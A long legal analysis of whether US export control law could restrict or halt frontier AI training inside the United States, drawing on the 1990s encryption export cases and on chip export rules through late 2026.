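# Export Control Law as a Means of Restricting Frontier AI Training Inside the United States

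## How export control law works and what stopping a training run would require

Export control law is the body of federal rules governing which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the United States or pass to foreigners already in the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act by writing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), granting licenses and pursuing violators. With a few exceptions, the law does not restrict what Americans do with American technology at home.

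On June 12, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government used export controls to order it to suspend access for every non-US national. The models had faced no export restriction before that, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and the order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Americans were not covered but lost access too, so an export order ended a domestic use that export law does not regulate. Whether such an order could also stop a company from training a model depends on what the law counts as an export and what a training run needs to keep going.

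### The acts that the statute regulates

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes three related regimes, each run by a different department: the Treasury enforces sanctions and freezes assets, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department handles commercial goods that could be turned into weapons or used alongside them. Commercial AI falls mostly under Commerce.

ECRA's reach depends on a few definitions in 50 U.S.C. § 4801. An *item* is "a commodity, software, or technology", and technology includes the information, in tangible or intangible form, that people need to develop, produce or use an item. Both chips and an engineer's explanation of how to keep a large training run stable can therefore be items.

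*Export* has two senses. The ordinary one is "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", in any manner, which takes in a file sent over the internet. The other needs no border. It is the "release or transfer of technology or source code" to "a foreign person in the United States", and lawyers call it a *deemed export*. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that marks out their coverage, treats such a disclosure as an export to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine executes. The disclosure itself is a *release*: a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or somebody passes it on in speech or writing. (Lawyers disagree about whether a person who merely types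 questions into a remote model receives a release of anything.)

An individual is a *foreign person* unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee, so the deemed export rule does not cover green card holders. A company is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. The American subsidiary of a foreign group is therefore not a foreign person, though some of its employees may be.

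Two further acts happen abroad. A *reexport* moves an item from one foreign country to another, or discloses technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end use or end user "within the same foreign country", such as a Norwegian company's sale of a rack of American chips to another Norwegian company. The statute has no term for the same sale between two American companies, such as one in Dallas and one in Austin.

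Congress built the President's power out of these terms. Under section 4812 of the U.S. Code, the President "shall control" two things. One is "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" within American jurisdiction. The other is "the activities of United States persons, wherever located", where those activities relate to any of six subjects:

- missiles
- nuclear bombs and other nuclear explosives
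- biological and chemical weapons
- complete factories for precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons
- maritime nuclear projects abroad
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

Congress added the word "security" to the last entry on the list in 2022. Because a US person includes anyone in the United States, this power over activities can apply to what someone does inside the country even when nothing crosses a border. It is the closest that section 4812 comes to regulating domestic conduct directly. But the power covers only the activities on the list, and training an AI model is not one of them.

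### The gap at home

A government lawyer seeking wider power would probably start with the policy statement in section 4811 of the U.S. Code. Some of its purposes are broad enough to fit a dangerous AI model, such as keeping items from being used for weapons proliferation or to disrupt critical infrastructure, and focusing controls on "core technologies" that could seriously threaten the United States. But these are purposes for controlling exports, related transfers and specific activities of US persons. The government may restrict exports that would harm American security by adding substantially to another country's military strength, or where a restriction would significantly further foreign policy, but in both cases "only to the extent necessary" and "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". Congress also made American leadership in science and technology one of the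 objectives, and it allowed the government to use any of this authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the section. An order to halt the country's most advanced computing research would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Section 4813 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Commerce "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", so long as no other law forbids it. Read naturally, this provision lets the Secretary make export controls work but does not turn a domestic act into an export. In reply, the government could cite Cremean, who observes that the drafters kept ECRA broad on purpose, to leave room for expansive agency interpretation, and argues that courts will uphold the agencies' export decisions. That kind of deference helps most when officials judge which technologies are dangerous and which destinations are risky, and much less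 when the government must overcome a definition that contains the words "same foreign country".

BIS's own regulations support this reading. They list activities that are not exports, reexports or transfers, including passing technology or software from one person in the United States to another who is not a foreign person, and shipping or moving items among the United States and its territories. One American can therefore give another the complete source code of a frontier model, along with the machine it runs on, without performing a regulated act.

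All items in the United States are "subject to the EAR", but the phrase only establishes jurisdiction. A license is required only where another provision says so, and BIS warns readers not to infer a requirement from the phrase alone. A chip in Texas, for example, is subject to the EAR even when no provision requires a license to use it.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally exempt technology and software that a person has made available to the public without restriction, as well as the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Research results become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them proprietary, so the research exemption is of little use to frontier developers, since most of them keep their best work secret.

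### How a license requirement arises

Even a genuine export usually needs no license. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the EAR that sets out what exporters may not do, a person may go ahead unless the regulations "affirmatively state" a requirement. Only a "relatively small percentage" of exports and reexports require an application, according to BIS's *General Information*. Whether a license is needed depends on the item's classification, its destination, who will use it, what they will use it for, and the exporter's other conduct, such as financing a weapons project.

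License requirements depend on an item's classification and its destination. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item an export control classification number (ECCN) and a reason for control, such as national security. The exporter then checks a country chart to see whether that reason triggers a license requirement for the destination. If it does, a standing license exception may still remove the need for a license. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the legal research institute LawAI, puts the list at more than 3,000 entries. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is designated EAR99, and most of it can go to most destinations without a license.

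End-use and end-user controls can apply whether or not the item is on the list. An exporter needs a license for an ordinary pump if they know it will be used in a chemical weapons plant. An ordinary item can also need a license if it is going to a company on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties whose activities the government considers contrary to American security or foreign policy interests.

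All of this takes rulemaking, which is slow. A quicker alternative is the *is-informed letter*. Section 4813 of the U.S. Code directs the Secretary of Commerce to keep a process for telling persons, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a rule, that they need a license "to export". The individual notice can be a private letter to a single company. Under one of the rules that implement this process, BIS may tell a company that specific exports need a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries. The company's license application then faces a presumption of denial.

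Under that rule and several others like it, a company whose goods are already in transit when the notice arrives may not proceed any further without a license, according to BIS's introduction to the end-use controls. For items made abroad, officials can give the notice orally if a signed written version follows within two working days.

Just Security reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. The letters typically concern sales to particular parties in China and often come before a broader public rule. Just Security saw nothing new in the use of a letter against Anthropic, if the order was in fact a letter, but called the order's breadth unprecedented.

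A letter can impose a license requirement overnight on an export that needed none the day before, but there must be an export for it to cover. Section 4813 refers to a license "to export", and a companion clause lets the Secretary send similar notices about Americans' support for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work. BIS defines a license as authorizing "an export, reexport, or other regulated activity", so a company doing none of those things has no license to apply for.

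### What a training run consists of

A frontier training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Engineers write code that feeds text and other data in batches to many thousands of specialized chips. For each batch, the chips measure how far the model's predictions are from the data and adjust its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to reduce the error. The system periodically saves a copy of the weights so that a hardware failure erases only hours of work. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers questions and carries out tasks.

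The physical inputs to a training run are chips and electric power, and the run needs both continuously. If either fails, the run stops, and it can restart from the last saved copy once the supply returns. Losing future chip deliveries doesn't stop the current run, which uses chips already installed, but it hampers the next, larger one.

Training also depends on staff, though the effect of losing them is harder to predict. A cluster can run overnight with few people watching, but someone has to find the cause when machines break or the model's error rises when it should fall. A company that lost a third of its researchers would slow down, and how much would depend on which researchers it lost. The company and its employees already have the code and know-how, so the government could more easily limit who else sees them than take them away.

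The stored weights are both the product and the point from which training can restart, so a company that could not lawfully keep or use them would lose the entire run. Testing goes on during and after training, partly to decide whether the model is fit to release, and may involve people outside the company. Revenue from a model comes too late to fund its own training run, but it helps pay for the next one and gives investors a reason to cover the rest of the cost.

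A LawAI memorandum divides the same ground into the broader categories of AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their dissemination. LawAI's short answer is that existing law could not provide full federal oversight of all three. The memorandum lists export controls as potentially applicable to licensing each of them, including creation. That listing is weak evidence against the gap described above, because the memorandum is deliberately overinclusive and the tools it describes have familiar limits. Deemed exports require a foreign person, the end-use rules require an export or a transfer abroad, and the rule on Americans' support for weapons and intelligence work covers only listed kinds of projects.

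Government action against a frontier developer could have three results, which arguments about export controls often blur. *Stopping release* means the developer cannot offer a model to some or all users. The model still exists, the company may still be able to use it internally, and work on the successor can continue. The June 2026 order had this result. *Slowing training* means runs start later, cost more, or go ahead with fewer chips or people, though none are forbidden. *Stopping training* means no company can begin or continue a frontier run on American soil. This could happen because a rule requires it, or as a *de facto halt*, which no rule requires but companies cannot avoid in practice.

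A long enough ban on release would slow training and might eventually end it, because a developer that cannot sell its models for a year has less money for chips. This effect would take time and depend on the company's reserves and its investors' patience. Proof that the government can stop a release overnight is therefore weak evidence that it can stop a training run.

### An engineer in Texas

Suppose an American engineer at an American company trains a frontier model in a Texas data center. The chips are American and already installed. Only American colleagues see the code, and the weights stay on the company's disks.

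The chips, code and weights never leave the country, so the engineer has exported nothing in the ordinary sense. No foreign person sees any technology or source code, so there is no deemed export. A reexport must start or take place in a foreign country, and an in-country transfer must take place within one, so the run involves neither. If the engineer sends the code to a colleague in California, the regulations expressly exclude that from the definition of an export. The engineer is a US person, but the rule on US persons' activities does not apply, because a general-purpose commercial model is neither a missile program nor a service to a foreign intelligence agency. Because none of the regulated acts has occurred, a letter telling the company that it needs a license to export the model would not stop the run.

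How dangerous an item is affects how the government classifies it and whether it would grant a license to export it, but danger does not turn an activity into an export. This remains true if the model is made a hundred times larger or is found to be capable of breaking into banks.

The change to this story most likely to happen on an ordinary working day is that a Canadian citizen without a green card joins the team and the engineer walks the new colleague through the source code. That conversation is a deemed export to Canada. It may not need a license, depending on how the government classifies the code and what it requires for Canada, and exemptions may apply. If the colleague had been born in China and had since become a Canadian citizen, the destination would still be Canada. If the colleague's only citizenship were Chinese, the destination would be China, and the license requirement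 could be quite different. If the colleague held a green card, there would be no export.

Even if its whole team is American, a company makes an export when it sends a usable copy of the weights to a data center in Norway. If the Norwegian operator then sends the copy to Sweden, that is a reexport, and if it gives the copy to another Norwegian firm, that is an in-country transfer. Storing an encrypted backup on a foreign server does not count as an export if the technology or software is unclassified and stays encrypted from end to end to the standard that BIS sets, no third party receives the means to decrypt it, and the company does not deliberately store it in one of a group of restricted countries.

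Work can require a license because of who the customer is, even if nothing is exported. An engineer in Texas who knowingly builds a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency needs a license for the work itself.

Two of the general prohibitions can also apply to conduct inside the country. The first forbids anyone to deal in an item while knowing that an export violation involving it is about to happen. If the engineer learns that a manager plans to send the weights abroad without a required license, the engineer may no longer store, use or transfer them. The second concerns denial orders, which bar a named person or company from taking part in exports. BIS states that these orders can forbid people they do not name from making "some transfers within a single country, either in the United States or abroad". The terms of the order would determine whether that includes a delivery of chips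 across town to the Texas data center.

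## Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only a person with the right key can read it. American programmers who wrote encryption software in the early 1990s were in much the same legal position as the engineer in Texas. They could write it, run it and sell it to other Americans without a license, but they needed the government's permission to send it abroad and often to explain it to a foreigner. Export rules never made strong encryption illegal inside the United States, but they did make it less common there. This history is probably the best evidence that an export control can change what Americans use at home.

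### A munition with no domestic ban

Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption exports. It treated encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and body armor, under the Arms Export Control Act and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The most thorough account is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written for Congress. It attributes two purposes to the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. The other was to let officials monitor and influence what companies developed. A company that wanted to export had to show its product to the government, and the government's response affected what the company built.

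The Munitions List was a bad place for a commercial product because the State Department could take as long as it liked over an export application and refuse it on very general grounds, and the company could not challenge the refusal in court. The Commerce Department, which ran the milder list for civilian goods, had to decide within 120 days and needed specific grounds to refuse. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used one of two named ciphers with 40-bit keys. The committee could find no analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

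Officials also interpreted their list broadly. The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if users could add it. The list did not mention such programs, but companies generally complied. Anyone who manufactured encryption software also had to register with the State Department, even if they had no plans to export it, though this amounted to paperwork. The committee found "no formal restrictions whatever" on the products Americans could buy or use.

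### The arithmetic of a 40-bit key

A key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles how many keys are possible. An attacker with no faster method can try them all, and a 40-bit key has only 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke the 40-bit encryption on an order form that somebody had sent to Netscape's online shop as a challenge. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January, as the National Research Council recounts, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same job in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. That machine tested about 830,000 keys a second. Dividing 1.1 trillion by 830,000 gives 1.3 million seconds, so it would have needed 15 days to try every key. The same division gives the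 times for longer keys:

| Key length | Where it came up | Possible keys | Time to try them all on the student's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Mass-market exports from 1992 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits | DES, a widely used standard cipher | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | A 1995 proposal to relax the rules | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | Netscape's browser for Americans | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

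Going from a 40-bit key to a 128-bit key multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁸⁸, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶. A government that bought 1,000 of these machines for $83 million could try every 40-bit key in 22 minutes and every 56-bit key in under three years. The machines would be of no practical use against a 128-bit key. Tech Monitor reported that the committee wanted products with 56-bit DES to be easily exportable, with the threshold rising as technology improved.

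### How the weak version reached Americans

A company that sold software worldwide could make a version with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners, or it could sell the weaker one to everybody. Writing two versions with different key lengths was fairly cheap. Most of the expense came from marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining two products, and it was higher for software that ran on many kinds of computer. About half of the industry's sales were abroad, so few companies could give up the foreign market. A separate American version made sense only if American customers wanted strong encryption enough to pay for it, and the National Research Council found that they seldom did.

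Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, kept two versions. The boxed version could use 128-bit keys, but the one offered over the internet had weak encryption because foreigners could download it. Most American users had the weak version because downloading was much more convenient, although the law allowed them to use the strong one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module that Americans could replace with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many of them never would.

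Uncertainty made companies more cautious than the rules required. The reasons for a refusal could be classified, and the NSA would not promise approval for a product that did not exist yet. One company stripped all the encryption features out of a product, including the identity checks that the rules exempted. Sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for verifying users on a network, usually removed its encryption code before putting the program online. The committee thought that small firms, which had no export lawyers, were most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

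The committee concluded that export controls pushed major vendors toward "lowest common denominator" products that could pass export review and still sell in the United States. Much of its evidence came from companies that wanted looser rules, and it conceded that few people anywhere used encryption, perhaps because few cared about security. But the FBI, which had no commercial stake in the rules, told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread and sales of encryption products inside the United States.

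The controls weakened the encryption built into the software that most people already had, but anyone in America who looked for a separate program with strong encryption could find one.

The government also tried to use this pressure to get companies to adopt key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key that investigators can obtain. In August 1995 it offered to relax the rules for keys of up to 64 bits if they were "properly escrowed". A company that accepted the offer and preferred to make a single product would have put escrow into its American software too, although no law required it.

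### From the State Department to the January 2000 rule

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton issued Executive Order 13026, which moved control over civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In a memorandum that day, the White House (1996) attributed the change to the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the market to the American economy. It also said that exports still needed control because criminals and foreign adversaries could use the same products. Commerce's interim rule, published in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30, imposed new controls for national security and foreign policy reasons.

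After the move, exporters still generally needed a license for every destination except Canada. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it, but the same code printed on paper was exempt.

Most of the loosening of export controls came with a rule of January 14, 2000, which let people export publicly available encryption source code without a license and let companies sell strong consumer products in most countries after a technical review. Phil Karn, an engineer who had sued over the old rules, wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that such source code was now "effectively freely exportable". The rule made exceptions to the license requirement but did not repeal it. Companies could now sell one strong product almost everywhere, so they had much less reason to give Americans a weak one.

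### Publishing as a possible crime

In 1991, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program he had written that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies went onto the internet and soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators and a grand jury in California examined whether this was the unlicensed export of a munition. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone, so no court decided the question.

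If an American put a program on an American server and a foreigner later downloaded it, the law was unclear about which of them had exported it. The National Research Council could find no formal document that answered the question, but it did find a 1994 letter in which the State Department seemed to accept either of two arrangements. One was a server that only people in the United States and Canada could reach. The other was a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice beside it saying that the software was for Americans and Canadians only. The letter did not bind the department in anyone else's case.

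Zimmermann's experience shows how an export investigation can burden a person who has only published within the United States. But the investigation did not stop him from writing software or Americans from using PGP.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Karn's case concerned a book and a floppy disk that contained the same encryption source code. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export the book, Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had the code printed at the back. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but when Karn then asked about the disk, it classified the disk as a munition.

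Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the statute barred courts from reviewing the classification. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protects source code, but upheld the control. He applied a more lenient test because the government was regulating the disk because it would help foreigners hide their messages, not because of the ideas the code expressed. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the code elsewhere, but Richey answered that the court would not second-guess the President on foreign policy. He also found it rational to treat the book differently from the disk, because retyping the printed code took time and effort.

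After the move to Commerce, Karn had to apply again under the new rules, and Commerce turned him down too. Karn reports that a new judge granted him an evidentiary hearing in February 1999, which would have let him test the government's reasons. After the January 2000 rule came out, he agreed to let the court dismiss the case as moot. Richey's opinion is still useful to a government lawyer, but it is only one trial judge's ruling.

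Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in February 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. That December she held that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because it lacked procedural safeguards. The Commerce Department was taking over the controls, so Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel also struck down the Commerce rules as they applied to encryption. She then suspended her order while the government appealed.

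In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals agreed with her by two to one. It held that encryption software "in its source code form", as people in the field use it, is expression for First Amendment purposes, and that the export rules were a prior restraint. The following month the Justice Department announced, in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), that it was asking the court to rehear the case. A majority of the eligible judges agreed to do so before a larger panel. Their order of September 30, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), also withdrew the panel's opinion, which people still quote but which has had no force as precedent since then.

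The rehearing never took place. The January 2000 rule changed the regulations first, and the court sent the case back to Patel. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules, and told her they did not want researchers "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. The Clearinghouse reports that she dismissed it for lack of standing, while Bernstein's site, cr.yp.to, reports that she did so for lack of ripeness. On either account, Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement, and Patel told him he could return to court if he did.

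*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog post, attributes the dismissal to a government strategy of softening the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The timing is consistent with this, though the White House had economic reasons unrelated to Bernstein for relaxing the controls. If an AI company sued over an export order, the government could likewise change the order, giving the company relief without a ruling that would protect anyone from a similar order later.

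### A law class without foreigners

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, had written a short encryption program for his students. Under the State Department's rules, showing it to a foreign student could count as an export. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (1996), his lawyers Scarselli, O'Neill and Vasvari said that he made students certify that they were citizens or permanent residents, and turned foreigners away, except for a few Canadians in 1994, whom he believed the rules exempted. He also kept the program out of faculty discussions when foreign colleagues were present, and refused his dean's request to share the course materials with a colleague in China.

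Junger could at least ask people for their citizenship before they entered the room. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic had no reliable way to screen its users like that in June 2026, which is why Americans lost access too. Netscape had a similar problem with downloads. When a company can't tell Americans from foreigners, Americans tend to end up under the same restrictions.

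In the complaint, Junger's lawyers also made an argument closer to the question of domestic training than anything in Karn's or Bernstein's case. They said that by requiring licenses for what people told each other inside the country, the executive had adopted "a de facto policy of restricting the domestic dissemination" of cryptographic information. They argued that domestic encryption policy was for Congress to make and that Congress had not delegated that power to the executive.

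The appeal was about free speech instead. The trial court had found source code not expressive enough to deserve protection. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate with one another. The judges wrote that what the code does when it runs still matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. National security can outweigh the interest in speech, but the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would relieve it "in a direct and material way".

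The court sent the case back for a decision on the amended rules, but Junger settled and no decision came. He explained in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that he did not want to risk the victory he already had. His is therefore the leading appellate ruling of the three. It establishes that the First Amendment covers source code but leaves open whether export controls on source code violate the amendment.

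### The attempt to control encryption at home

In 1997, some officials asked Congress to limit encryption inside the United States. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, argued that investigators needed a way to read encrypted messages wherever people sent them. The House was then considering a bill to loosen the export rules. Representatives Michael Oxley of Ohio and Thomas Manton of New York proposed an amendment that would have required encryption products made or sold in the United States to give investigators immediate access to the unscrambled text. The House Commerce Committee rejected the amendment in September, 35 to 16.

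This is fairly good evidence of how people in government understood their powers. By then they had used export licenses to shape commercial software for five years, and had recently tried to trade looser licenses for escrow. If they had thought the export statutes let them regulate encryption between Americans, they would have had little reason to risk the public defeat they suffered when they asked Congress for that power. The evidence isn't conclusive, because officials sometimes ask for a clear statute when they already have an arguable one, and a committee vote does not change the law.

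In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a system in which developers would need approval to train or release a model. They conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation, partly because of the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

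Karn, Bernstein and Junger all wanted to publish their code. A frontier developer usually wants to keep its weights secret, so a right to publish is of little use to it. Developers of open models are closer to Bernstein's position. The 2025 rule on model weights did not apply to published weights.

Encryption software also differs from model weights in how it can be copied. It was hard to control because one copy abroad could become a million, and because people could carry the underlying knowledge across a border in their heads. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of PGP's source code and rebuilt the working program from it. A stolen file of weights is just as easy to copy, but printing it would be impractical. At four characters a weight and 3,000 characters a page, a model with a trillion weights would fill more than a billion pages.

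Encryption software and frontier AI models differ most in what it takes to make them. Junger wrote his encryption program himself, for a class. No scarce input was needed, so a government had nothing it could restrict to stop Americans or foreigners from writing such software. A frontier model needs a huge number of specialized chips and a great deal of money, which gives a government something to control, though chips already installed in Texas remain outside the definition of an export.

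The cost of training could also make the two-versions mechanism more powerful than it was in the 1990s. A 128-bit browser cost little more to write than a 40-bit one, so Netscape wrote both, and the strong version existed even though most Americans did not have it. If the strong version had cost billions of dollars and Netscape had needed foreign customers to pay for it, a rule that closed the foreign market might have kept anyone from building it. An AI developer in that position might train a smaller model that it could sell everywhere, much as software companies settled for 40-bit encryption.

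An export rule could plausibly slow training by reducing the foreign income that pays for it, but this did not happen with encryption in the 1990s, because companies always had enough money to develop software with longer keys. The effect on AI training would depend on how much of the developer's income came from abroad and whether American customers and investors would replace what was lost. A developer might even decide that the model was worth training for its own use.

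### Whether weights are speech

If source code is speech, a developer could argue that model weights are too, and that an order restricting them needs First Amendment justification. Mark and Scher think this argument would probably fail. People don't discuss a model weight by weight. The weights are instructions to a machine, which makes them more like compiled object code, and the Bernstein panel had confined its holding to source code. The First Amendment likely does protect training code, which resembles Snuffle because engineers write it, read it and discuss it with each other.

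One weakness of this argument is that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion. Mark and Scher warn that the case is not binding, but they wrongly attribute this to the government withdrawing the case. The Sixth Circuit's comparison to a musical score is a better test, and weights seem to fail it because no one can read them the way a musician reads a score. A developer could reply that the Ninth Circuit panel's holding depended partly on how people in the field used the code. Researchers exchange open weights, study them and publish what they find, which looks more like communication than running a chatbot does. Mark and Scher also acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, so no one can cleanly separate its functional parts from its expressive ones.

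Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way. In Bernstein's case, Judge Patel faulted the State Department's licensing scheme for lacking procedural safeguards. Courts reviewing prior restraints generally look for a deadline for the official's decision and a prompt hearing before a judge. An is-informed letter with no deadline for acting on the license application would be vulnerable on both points if weights were speech.

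Winning the free-speech argument would help a developer publish a model or show its code to a foreign colleague. It would help less with the training run itself, because adjusting weights on chips inside a locked building doesn't communicate anything to anyone.

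## Chip controls and the supply of chips to American data centers

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted foreign sales of the chips that frontier training depends on. The restrictions are meant to slow China's progress in AI, and an American company needs no license to buy chips for a data center in Texas. But factories in Taiwan make most of those chips from American designs, and export law regulates several steps in that process.

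### What the rules measure

BIS decides which chips to restrict mainly by their *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Longer numbers take more work, so multiplying by length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992.

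The first rule, of October 7, 2022, restricted chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and its successor, the H100, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a Washington think tank report by Allen and Goldston (2025), says BIS later concluded that such chips gave Chinese customers "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

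In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition and added a test of computing power per unit of chip area, to stop companies from getting under the limit by selling smaller chips. LawAI quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying of any chip redesigned to get around the new limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which fell just under the new limits, but it sold for more than a year before the government acted.

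| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | License required since 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | Free of the 2022 rule, restricted in October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | License required since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | Free of the 2022 rule, restricted in October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Under the 2023 limits, stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
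| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | Too powerful for the January 2026 relaxation |

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The 2022 rule was aimed at China. The 2023 update added other countries that worried American officials. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a further requirement based on where a company is headquartered, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by taking delivery elsewhere. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for advanced chips that would have applied worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

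The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of that rule only on November 19, 2026, in a new rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes in detail. Sending advanced chips to three groups of countries again requires a license. These are roughly the countries under American arms embargoes and those that raise security or missile concerns. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on to China. In those five countries, customers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

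The rule also restricts renting. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That threshold equals about 760 H200s, at 15,824 TPP each, which is a small cluster by frontier standards.

China can still buy some chips directly. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 and then stopped. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000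 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

### Rules that put American buyers first

The conditions on H200 sales to China protect American customers. An exporter must certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from American orders. BIS also caps the volume of a chip sold to China at half the volume that goes to American customers.

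Congress has considered going further with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia lobbied lawmakers in 2025, with White House backing, to remove the act from the annual defense bill.

Three other measures were close to joining the 2026 defense bill in early December. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted, and Faisal describes his as the last approval that the bills needed to go into the package:

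- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, after giving those countries 150 days to align their own rules.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where exported chips are.

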